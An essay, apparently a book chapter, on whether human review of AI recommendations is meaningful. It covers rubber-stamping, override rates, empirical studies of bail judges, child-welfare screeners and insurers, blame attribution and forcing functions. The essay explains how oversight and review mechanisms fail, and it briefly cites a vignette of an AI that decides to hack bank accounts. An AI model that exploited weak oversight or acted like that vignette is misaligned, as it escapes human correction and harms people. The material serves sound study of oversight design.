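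Enoch's example suggests better evidence. He trusts his friend because he has repeatedly come to share the friend's view. The committee could record its own preference between pairs of principles before seeing the software's, apply both principles to old messages, and have members judge the results months later without knowing which principle the software favoured. If they sided with the software in 15 of 20 disagreements, luck would be an unlikely explanation, since a fair coin gives 15 or more heads in 20 tosses only about 2% of the time. The members would need to judge the results without seeing the software's arguments, or the test might measure its persuasiveness instead.

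Even this record could mislead the members, because they might share a blind spot with the people whose preferences trained the software. More reviews by the same members would not reveal it, so patients and interpreters should judge some of the results too.

Each of these tests relies on somebody's moral judgement to recognise a terrible principle, decide which differences between cases are relevant, or say which results were better. A mechanic's customer can check whether the car starts without knowing anything about clutches, but the committee has no way to check the software's moral judgement without using its own. It would have to do much of the moral thinking it hoped to leave to the software before it could establish that the software is the better moral judge.

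## Rubber-stamping: what approval records show

Suppose the hospital's committee has considered twenty ranked shortlists in two years and adopted the top principle every time. Its minutes would not show whether it was rubber-stamping, which means approving recommendations without a review that could have changed the result. The minutes would be the same if the committee had compared the principles on every list and found no reason to object.

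Only a bad list, such as one headed by "answer wealthy patients first", would distinguish the careful committee from one that rubber-stamps, because the careful committee would refuse it. Rubber-stamping therefore depends on whether the review could have changed the outcome, not on how good the principles are or how often the reviewer agrees with the software. A reviewer who agrees every time may have reviewed every list properly.

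A genuine review can also be bad. If the members study a safe principle, misjudge it and replace it with a dangerous one, they haven't rubber-stamped anything. The mistake is their own, and they bear more responsibility for it than if they had never looked at the principle.

### What an override rate can prove

The override rate is the share of recommendations that a reviewer rejects or changes. It is easy to calculate from a log, but it means little unless we also know how often the machine is wrong.

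Suppose software makes 10,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 10% of them are wrong. Reviewers who override 1% reject only 100, so even if they choose perfectly, they miss 900 of the 1,000 errors. In general,

largest possible share of errors caught = override rate ÷ error rate,

up to a maximum of 100%. If the software errs in only 0.5% of cases, an override rate of 0.5% is consistent with perfect review. It is also consistent with reviewers who choose their 50 overrides at random, and who will probably spoil 50 good recommendations without correcting a single bad one.

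| Errors in 10,000 recommendations | Overrides | How the reviewers choose | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | Every override corrects an error | 900 |
| 50 | 50 | Every override corrects an error | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | At random | About 100 |
| 50 | About 150 | They catch every error but also reject 1% of good recommendations | About 100 |

The reviewers in the last row miss nothing, yet they double the number of errors, because good recommendations vastly outnumber bad ones. If q is the share of overrides that correct an error, then for yes-or-no decisions

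final error rate = machine's error rate − override rate × (2q − 1).

Overriding the machine reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are correct, so a high override rate doesn't prove that the reviewers are any good. But if we know that the machine is often wrong, a low rate shows that they are approving many of its errors.

### Judges who overrode often and badly

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied decisions made by bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm estimated the risk that each defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges did not rubber-stamp these recommendations. They overrode the algorithm in 18% of all cases, and in more than half of the cases where it recommended detention.

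To find out whether the overrides helped, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a judge who releases fewer people will usually see less misconduct even if she can't tell who is dangerous. They couldn't observe what detained defendants would have done if released, but the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so they could estimate this from similar defendants whom other judges had released.

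"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" found that 90% of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the remaining 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court administrator with only the override log could not have told them apart. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the worse judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing that police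 had arrested another released defendant for a serious violent offence.

These findings are a good reason to doubt the skill of most of the judges, but not their control over the decisions. A judge who detains a harmless person against the algorithm's advice can't blame the algorithm. The hospital's committee would be just as clearly responsible if it replaced a good principle with a worse one.

How often judges follow an algorithm's advice also depends on factors that have little to do with how carefully they review it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendant misconduct hardly changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*,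 compared bail cases with and without a recommendation and found that advice to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of certain decisions for the judge. For example, a judge might expect less criticism for a release that goes wrong if the algorithm had advised it.

### A computer fault that tested the reviewers

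The most direct way to learn how reviewers respond to wrong recommendations is to give them some. Doing this deliberately in child protection would be unethical, but a computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had the same effect.

Call workers there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scored most reports from 1 to 20. It marked those with the highest predicted risk of a child's removal from home as "mandatory" investigations, which a worker could decline only with a supervisor's approval. For some time, the system miscalculated some of the tool's inputs, often as zero, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

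The workers investigated 66% of all the reports marked as mandatory and 57% of those the tool had marked by mistake. They overrode the wrong marks somewhat more often than marks overall, but they still investigated most of the wrongly marked families.

They were much better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The results suggest that they were right to do so, because social workers accepted for services more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

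The fault was often mild, and a "wrong" score here means one that differed from the score the tool should have displayed. That intended score might also have been a poor guide to a child's safety. But the pattern is hard to explain unless the workers were using other information. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the workers had learned the job before the tool existed and could still see the correct data in the county's original records.

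The hospital's committee has neither advantage. It sees ten principles and their scores, but not the reasons and preferences from which the software derived them. If it has never chosen principles without a ranked list, it also has no earlier practice to draw on. The call workers are good evidence that people can catch a machine's mistakes, but weaker evidence that this committee would.

### When reviewers almost always agree

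Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Staff asked each person 24 questions, the system calculated a profile, and staff could change it before approving it. According to official data cited in Tarkowski's *Poland*, staff changed the profile in less than 1% of cases. If the algorithm was wrong about at least one person in ten, staff left more than nine-tenths of its mistakes uncorrected.

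Staff agreed with the tool despite their doubts about it. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) cites a government evaluation in which 44% of staff called the tool useless for their everyday work, yet for many of them it still made the final decision. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it, partly because they worked around it without openly correcting it.

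The official figure may therefore understate how much the staff decided. GISWatch reports that some adjusted the profile to suit the unemployed person. Staff also chose which answers to enter, so they could have entered answers that produced the profile they wanted without leaving an override in the log. Those who did follow the algorithm were not necessarily lazy, since *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) identifies policy, organisational, professional and technological influences on their oversight.

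Prisons in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend. Staff enter information about the inmate, the tool produces a risk level, and about a hundred employees known as validators decide whether that level fits the information. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes a justice official, Jordi Camps, as saying the validators' decision matches the tool's "in 95% of cases, if not more". The figure is his estimate and does not come from a published log.

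Data from 2014 suggest that the tool was often wrong. It labelled 77% of the people who reoffended as medium or high risk, and 57% of those who did not as low risk. About 82% of the people it labelled as medium or high risk did not reoffend. Together, these figures imply that roughly 110 of every 1,000 inmates reoffended, and that the tool's label failed to match what happened in about 408 cases:

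- It gave a low-risk label to 25 people who reoffended.
- It gave a medium- or high-risk label to 383 people who did not.

If validators change at most 50 labels in 1,000, they can correct no more than an eighth of these mismatches. They could be rubber-stamping, but a careful validator with no further information might also have agreed with nearly every label. About 18% of the people with a medium- or high-risk label reoffended, compared with about 5% of those with a low-risk label, so the labels did distinguish between more and less risky groups. A mismatch is not necessarily a mistake, just as a forecast of an 18% chance of rain is not wrong if the day stays dry. The tool has also changed since 2014, so its recent error rate may be different.

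Review times can reveal more than agreement rates. ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company documents. An algorithm flagged tests and procedures that Cigna did not consider acceptable for the patient's diagnosis, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months, which would have left her less than ten seconds for each even if she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days.

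Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", said it had created the system to speed up payments, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. But if the documents are accurate, the doctors were rubber-stamping, however good the algorithm was. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so nothing in the file could have changed the decision.

Other officials at Cigna had made a real choice earlier, in 2014, when they considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list of procedures that the algorithm checked. They estimated that this would lead to more than 17,800 additional rejections a year, save about $2.4 million and create "a negative customer experience", and they added the test. A patient with an unpaid bill for that test has more reason to blame the people who adopted the rule than the doctor who signed her letter.

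This supports the idea behind having a person select an AI's principles. People can exercise real control over a rule even if nobody properly reviews the decisions that follow from it, but only if they weigh the rule as those officials did. The hospital's committee has the same job as the officials, but it could approve principles without properly reviewing them, as the doctors did with decisions.

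### Disagreement that protects nobody

A group of professionals had the opposite record in an experiment by the European Commission's research centre, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Germany and Italy to choose between pairs of applicants for a loan or a job. Some decided alone, while others saw grades from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

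The participants did not follow either AI closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the AI. Yet they followed the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one, and it affected their choices. Participants who decided alone somewhat favoured women. Those with the fair AI showed no gender bias, and those with the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians.

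An auditor who saw how often these people disagreed with the AI would probably have been reassured. But they disagreed about the wrong things, and they absorbed enough of the AI's bias to reverse the direction of their own. The same could happen to a committee that rejects half of the software's principles over their wording but accepts the rest, all of which favor speed.

In interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants, people said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. This suggests that some reviewers would not stop discrimination even if they noticed it. Participants also asked for better guidance on when to override an AI.

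Another experiment tested whether people catch large errors more often than small ones. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* describes how Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova asked 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, to predict other people's results in a maths test from short profiles. The students could get an estimate from a statistical model or from a person. The two estimates were almost identical, and the students knew that both sources were equally accurate on average.

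When the students had to accept the estimate unchanged, 66% chose the model. When they could adjust it, the share rose by 7 percentage points, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to correct large errors than small ones, and when they did correct a large error, they tended to change the estimate by less.

This is worrying if human reviewers are expected to stop serious errors. But the students had no training in the task and little information beyond a short profile, so they may have been unable to recognise a badly wrong estimate. The call workers in Allegheny County, who had both training and records, did better.

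### Does a reviewer make a bad tool look acceptable?

The students' greater willingness to use a model they could adjust bears on an influential criticism of human oversight. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. Green argues roughly as follows:

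1. Governments justify the use of faulty or controversial algorithms by pointing to people who can overrule them.
2. Those people usually can't catch the algorithms' faults.
3. Therefore, human oversight makes the algorithms seem acceptable without making them safe.

Green has good evidence that officials and courts use the justification in premise 1. Allegheny County defended its tool partly by citing workers' willingness to use their own discretion. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed risk scores to inform criminal sentences as long as judges had discretion over how to use them. AlgorithmWatch reports that an inmate in Catalonia would find it very difficult to appeal against RisCanvi's output, because judges consider that the prison administration makes the actual decision. The validators who agree with the tool at least 95% of the time therefore help shield it from challenge.

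It is harder to know whether governments would have given up these tools if they couldn't point to a reviewer. Sele and Chugunova's result suggests that oversight makes people more willing to use an algorithm, but the increase was a modest 7 percentage points among students, and a government agency may behave differently.

The best reply to Green challenges premise 2. He acknowledges that the call workers overrode many of the tool's errors, but treats this as an exception to a large body of discouraging research. De-Arteaga and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that people who can contradict the machine are valuable because technical faults are always possible and every statistical model makes mistakes. They recommend designing systems to help people find those errors. On this view, the research mostly counts against reviewers who lack the time, information or experience they need,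 and the remedy is to equip them better.

Green could accept much of this, since he doesn't want governments to abandon human oversight and leave decisions to algorithms. He wants an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, provide evidence that its proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval before it starts. The two sides mainly disagree about what to assume when there is no evidence. Green's position seems stronger, because a reviewer who has never caught an error looks as reassuring on paper as one who catches them all.

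If the hospital tells patients that its ethics committee approved the assistant's principles, they will assume the committee could have blocked a dangerous principle. If it couldn't have, patients would be better off without the announcement, because without it they might ask who had checked the principles.

### From repeated cases to a single principle

The bail judges and call workers made thousands of decisions, while a committee might choose an assistant's principles once a year. Even the twenty lists in the opening example would prove little. If the software's top principle is the right choice 90% of the time, a perfect committee would agree with all twenty lists with a probability of

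0.9^20 ≈ 12%.

If the software is right 98% of the time, the probability rises to about 67%. Twenty approvals in a row are therefore suspicious if the software is mediocre, but not if it is excellent. A hospital whose committee has considered only two lists, and approved both, can conclude almost nothing from those approvals.

Overrides are also harder to interpret when the choice is between principles. A committee that rejects the top-ranked principle, "serve more patients per hour", for the second, "increase the number of patients served each hour", has overridden the software without changing anything. Another committee might tell the supplier in advance to score every principle on how it would affect urgent patients, then approve the top one. Its override rate would be zero, although it had done more than anyone to determine the result. It would have used its influence before the software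 made a recommendation, as the Polish staff may have done by choosing their answers with a profile in mind.

Committees usually work slowly, so they can avoid the Cigna doctors' most obvious failing, which was haste. But the extra time helps only if they spend it in a way that could reveal a problem. An afternoon's debate could show that a principle is cruel, but not that the assistant uses a message's spelling to judge how long it will take. A committee can therefore properly review what a principle means and still rubber-stamp how the assistant will apply it.

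Because committees decide as groups, their procedure can matter as much as their members' care. Suppose each of five members has a 30% chance of noticing a flaw, independently of the others. If one objection is enough to make the whole committee look again, the chance that it catches the flaw is

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%.

If the members vote without discussion and at least three must notice the flaw on their own, the chance of catching it is only about 16%. The minutes would show a unanimous or majority vote in either case. The first figure is probably too optimistic, because members who have read the same list and trust the same software tend to miss the same things.

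The largest difference is that moral questions have no agreed right answer, which also makes automation bias hard to prove on them. Angelova and colleagues could measure bail judges' skill because the law gave the judges a single measurable aim. They note that measuring skill is much harder in sentencing or college admissions, where decision-makers may pursue several aims. A hospital's principles also serve several aims, and without an agreed way to count the software's errors, we can't calculate the largest share of them that a committee could have caught, or what proportion of its overrides were improvements.

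But we can find out whether a committee is rubber-stamping without knowing which principle is best. The hospital could tell the members that it will give them practice lists at some point, then mix a few in with the real ones. One of these could have a principle that everybody there would reject, such as "answer wealthy patients first", at the top with a high score. If the members approve it, their review could not have changed much. Rejecting it would show that they catch flaws that obvious. To find out whether they would also notice that a principle about speed endangers patients who need an interpreter, the hospital would have to plant a flaw that is just as hard to see, and somebody there would have to think of that flaw first.

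## Who feels responsible and who is blamed

Suppose the hospital's committee fails that kind of test and approves a planted principle that favours wealthy patients. The members may still feel responsible for how the assistant treats people, and a patient whose message the assistant put last may still blame them, but neither the feeling nor the blame shows that they are responsible.

Being responsible depends on what the members controlled and what they knew or should have known. Feeling responsible is a state of mind. People are held responsible when others demand an explanation, assign blame or impose a penalty. The three often don't occur together. A nurse can feel guilty about a patient nobody could have saved, while the manager who left the ward short of staff feels no guilt. If a survey found that 90% of the nurse's colleagues blamed her, it would measure only their opinions. She is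 responsible only if blaming her is appropriate, and her colleagues could be wrong about that.

Evidence about feelings and blame matters for other reasons. Members who feel responsible may read the list more carefully, as pilots who felt accountable for their performance checked their automation more often. After a harm, blame affects who apologises, who pays and who has a reason to fix the assistant.

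### What a second option restores

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how the number of options affects how responsible people feel. In the study, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone in ten short videos. Near the end of each, the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, a broken camera or a nearby obstacle, and the participant had seven seconds to choose what it should do. The screen always showed six actions, such as flying higher or landing immediately. One group could select any of them. For the other groups, a simulated AI greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one available.

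In the first nine videos, only one action would save the drone, and the AI never removed that action. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would have a crash to judge. They then rated how much they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

People who could select only one action felt less responsible than those who could select two, four or six. The latter three groups did not differ significantly from each other. People with one action also gave lower ratings of how far they had caused the crash and how well they had understood and foreseen it.

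In the first nine videos, people with one action were more accurate, since their only option was correct. Surprisingly, people with two actions were not significantly more accurate than those with six, even though random guessing would be right half the time with two actions and only a sixth of the time with six. So the only restriction that clearly made the drone safer was the one that reduced felt responsibility.

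How participants judged the AI is less clear. The researchers' summary reports no change in how responsible participants thought the AI was, but their detailed results include a difference between the group with one action and the group with six. Ratings of the developer did not differ.

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making people feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains. But they warn that this could tempt designers to offer pseudo-choices, which give people options but no real way to affect what matters. The idea comes from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024), which gives the example of a stop button that doesn't work. The paper distinguishes such options from real but unattractive ones, such as halting an entire production line for no reason.

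The experiment supports the warning better than the reassurance. Nobody could have prevented the crash that participants rated, so even a choice of six actions was a pseudo-choice in that case. The people who had several actions presumably didn't know this and thought they might have picked the wrong one. So they felt more responsible because they had options, not because they had more control over the crash.

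Choosing among ten rewordings of the speed principle would be a pseudo-choice for the hospital's committee, because the patient would wait just as long whichever one the members adopted. Sending the list back would be a real option, even if it delayed the assistant by months. A list with one reasonable principle and nine terrible ones is harder to classify. The vote would matter, because the members could adopt a terrible principle and hurt people. Yet Faas and colleagues think it would be unreasonable to hold an overseer responsible if an AI left that person a choice between one suitable action and one unsuitable one.

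That seems too sweeping. In the first nine videos, the group with two actions had one that worked and one that did not. The wrong one was a mistake people had often made in an earlier study, though, so there was still something to work out. It would be more accurate to say that people are responsible for whatever their options let them affect. The committee would be to blame for adopting a terrible principle from the list, but if it adopted the reasonable one, it would not be responsible for the lack of a better one.

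The experiment gives little sign that losing felt responsibility makes people careless. An earlier paper on the same participants, *Give Me a Choice* (2024), found that people with one action felt less autonomous, and that this gap grew as they went through the videos. They also found the task less meaningful than people with two or six actions did, but they did not report significantly less motivation. They decided faster, but they had little to decide with only one action available.

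The participants were not drone experts, and no real drone crashed. A committee with an afternoon to discuss ten principles might notice a pseudo-choice that someone with seven seconds would miss.

### Sharing the blame with a machine

People don't always blame an AI partner when they can, according to four experiments with 1,801 people in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026). Participants read about a team that processed bank loans, made up of either two people or a person and an AI. An investigation found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but nothing in the story showed which member was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100.

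Participants assigned the human 7 to 14 points more when the partner was an AI. This happened whether they imagined themselves in the team or judged somebody else, and whether the team had falsified clients' finances or just misnumbered some files.

People working with an AI did not always take most of the blame. In the first experiment, participants gave themselves 41 points when they had a human colleague and 48 when they had an AI, so the split was closer to even with an AI. In the other three experiments, the human's share with an AI partner was between 56 and 65 points.

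Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. Participants saw the AI as less free to act on its own than a human colleague, and in the second experiment this perception accounted statistically for about 44% of the difference in how much responsibility they assigned to each. They also thought the AI had less of a mind, but that did not explain the difference. The autonomy explanation would also fit the drone experiment, where people with only one available action had less freedom to choose and felt less responsible.

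The researchers say that an even split would have been the right answer, since participants had no evidence against either member. That is doubtful if the partner is software. Most philosophers think that today's software can't deserve blame, so the right number of points for the AI may be zero. Participants could also divide blame only between the two members, so some may have given the human points that they would rather have given to the bank or the AI's developer.

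### Following advice and giving instructions

If a ranked shortlist counts as advice, following it might earn the committee some leniency. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, used real money to test whether advice reduces punishment. Some participants chose between keeping 100 points for themselves and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. They first received advice from GPT-4, advice from a person or no advice. Another 633 people then judged these choices and could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, with each point spent taking three from the person they were judging.

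| Advice before a selfish choice | Points spent on punishment, advice from AI | Points spent on punishment, advice from a person |
|---|---|---|
| Be selfish | 4.33 | 4.35 |
| Be generous | 6.03 | 6.21 |

With no advice, the average was 5.41. So following selfish advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth, and ignoring generous advice increased it, but whether the advice came from an AI or a person made no significant difference. The judges considered people slightly more responsible, by about two points out of 100, when they had followed selfish advice from an AI rather than from a person. This result was exploratory, and the difference did not affect how much the judges were willing to pay to punish.

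The hospital's committee could therefore expect some leniency for taking the top-ranked principle, perhaps the same amount as if human consultants had ranked the list. It could expect harsher treatment if the list had included a warning about emergencies. However, the judges could punish only the person who acted, not the adviser, whereas a patient can also blame the supplier.

When the committee adopts a principle, it is also giving the assistant an instruction. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people to rate blame from 0 to 100 in a set of stories. In some, a human gave an instruction and an AI carried it out by hacking bank accounts. In others, the roles were reversed.

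| Instruction | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human tells AI to make money; AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| Human tells AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| AI tells human to make money; human decides to hack | 94 | 26 |
| AI tells human to make money by hacking | 87 | 57 |

People blamed a human who specified the crime much more than one who only set the goal. When an AI explicitly ordered a human to hack and the human did it, people blamed the human more than the AI. When the roles were reversed, they did not blame the AI more than the human. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to refuse.

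The principle "serve more patients per hour" is like the instruction to make money, because it sets a goal and leaves the means to the assistant. If the pattern carries over, people would blame the committee less for adopting it than for adopting "answer messages in broken English last", even if both had the same effect on the patient. A committee that wanted to avoid blame would then have a reason to prefer principles whose effects are hardest to foresee. In the die-roll experiments, vague goals also made it easier for people to ask a machine for dishonest results.

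In another version of the story, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests. This led people to assign less responsibility to the human user, but not to the AI. So the committee's share of blame may depend partly on whether anybody mentions the supplier.

If a court wants someone to pay, any blame that people assign to an AI has to be moved to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 Americans act as jurors in cases such as a voice-cloning scam. At first, 36% of them assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked the jurors to divide the fault again. In between 27% and 73% of the affected judgements, depending on how the researchers counted, some of that fault moved to the AI's user or to the victim. Jurors in the hospital case might likewise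 blame the patient for not telephoning.

Most of these results come from vignettes, short invented stories that state exactly who did what. Real patients usually have to work that out, often from what the hospital and the supplier tell them. Participants also had nothing to lose by blaming themselves, whereas a committee member might lose her job. Leib and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using real money, but the sums were small. None of the experiments involved someone who had selected an AI's principles.

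### Moral crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, a person who had little control over the failure can take the blame. Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the person protects the technology.

One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, when part of a reactor's core melted. Operators had shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and newspapers reported that human error was mainly to blame. But the control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank, and the operators inferred it from a misleading reading. The plant's managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe.

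A person in a crumple zone may still have done something wrong. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The driver may have been watching television at the time, so some blame was probably fair. Elish objects that attention settled on the driver when other people had at least as much control over the car.

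Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error in a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could learn of the error only from patients who felt pain. The public learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had traced the fault. Crumple zones are more likely to form right after a highly publicised accident, and when the machine has worked as designed.

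The hospital's assistant worked as designed, since it followed its principle. If a newspaper reported the patient's case the next day, its reporters could most easily find out that an ethics committee had voted for that principle. The scoring formula and the 990 rejected candidates would take longer to explain.

But the committee had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. It had time to think, no alarms were sounding, and it could have added an exception for emergencies. So whether it is a crumple zone depends on which harm it is blamed for. Its members deserve some blame for a delay they could have foreseen from the words "more patients per hour", but not the supplier's share. They would be a crumple zone if people blamed them for harm that occurred because the assistant judged messages by their spelling, or because the software had removed every principle about urgency without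 their knowledge.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that people who set an AI agent's rules in advance must answer for what it does, whether or not they were at fault, because they had an opportunity to take precautions. The committee would therefore still be answerable, but this does not imply that it deserves blame.

The argument fits people who follow Baum and colleagues' recommendations by specifying the agent's rules and values, deciding when it must hand a case to a human, inspecting the results and revising the rules. A committee that picks one sentence from a list has done almost none of this. If the committee was free to do more, it should at least be able to tell the patient why it didn't, but if the hospital gave it only ten sentences and one vote, the hospital should give that explanation.

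### Who gains when the blame moves

The supplier has the most obvious interest in having a committee choose. When a patient is harmed, it can say that its software only offered suggestions and that the hospital's own experts picked one. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes a similar pattern with medical chatbots, in which a nurse assigned to check the chatbot is blamed for missing its mistake, while providers disclaim responsibility for downstream harm. The hospital's managers may also gain if complaints go to the committee instead of to whoever bought the assistant and allowed three minutes for the vote.

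Shifting blame can also make future harm more likely. Suppose the supplier could test its lists for danger to urgent patients at a cost of £20,000, and the test would prevent harm worth £100,000. If the supplier expects to bear half the cost of any harm, testing saves it £50,000, so it has good reason to test. If the committee's vote reduces the supplier's share to 10%, testing saves it only £10,000, and it will be tempted to skip the test.

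The hospital now has £90,000 at stake and could pay the supplier to run the test. Nguyen and colleagues similarly point out that the developer of an AI model and the business that deploys it can agree by contract how to share liability. But a hospital will ask for this test only if somebody there suspects that the lists might be dangerous, and the supplier is much better placed to know.

The patient may also not benefit from having a named committee to blame. Its members can apologise and change the principle at their own hospital, but they cannot change the scoring formula, which may keep ranking speed first for every other hospital that buys the assistant.

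## What makes the selection the chooser's own

An ethics committee can't change a supplier's scoring formula, but it can change how it uses the resulting list. Seven conditions might make a selection the committee's own: power to change or reject the list, a view formed before seeing the ranking, access to what the software left out, trials on concrete cases, reasons in the members' own terms, enough time, and power to revise the choice later. The evidence for these conditions is uneven, and each has drawbacks.

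### Power to change or reject the list

The power to change or refuse the list guards against false choices, such as ten rewordings of the speed principle. If members can edit a principle, write an eleventh or send all ten back, the supplier no longer determines what they can adopt.

In 2020 the British exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in EU institutions, describes the group in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

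People who can reject every option may rarely do so. Faas and colleagues report that participants in the drone experiment rejected every available action in fewer than 2% of about 2,800 decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. A committee will likewise seldom reject a whole list of principles if that leaves the hospital with thousands of unread messages. The power to edit the list is more useful in practice, because members can fix a principle without giving up the assistant.

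### Deciding before looking

A member who writes down her own view before opening the list can compare the ranking with it. This guards against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

Deciding first is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people think before they accept a recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three such functions in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong for a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it.

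| Participants who found the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals for which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing functions helped people resist bad advice, but they still did much worse on those meals than they would have with no advice. Overall performance did not improve significantly. A rise of 19 percentage points on a quarter of the meals should have added almost five points to the total, but the total rose by only one, so people with forcing functions probably did slightly worse when the AI was right.

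The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that writing down an answer is better than waiting for the advice. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a hospital shouldn't choose a procedure by asking its committee which feels most helpful. The benefits were greatest for people who enjoy hard thinking.

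A more recent experiment, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), had less encouraging results. Its 214 participants reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks, along with drafts based on those plans. Three of the five plans contained a planted error. One group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

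People who examined assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who considered changes accepted it most often, but no group differed significantly from the one that got no extra questions. The group that examined assumptions also had the highest raw accuracy, but its odds of being accurate were lower than those of the group without questions once the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks. Participants rated doing both exercises as the most helpful, although it did not significantly reduce their errors.

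These tasks had right answers, and the participants were not choosing moral principles for anyone. For a hospital, the results support deciding first as a simple precaution, but they don't show that it solves the problem. Deciding first also leaves a record, which is useful whether or not it improves accuracy. In the usual experimental version, which *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) calls a judge-advisor system, a person answers, sees the advice and answers again, so researchers can measure how much the advice changed the answer. A committee could use its notes to do the same. Members should write them separately, or the first confident speaker may influence them as much as the ranking does.

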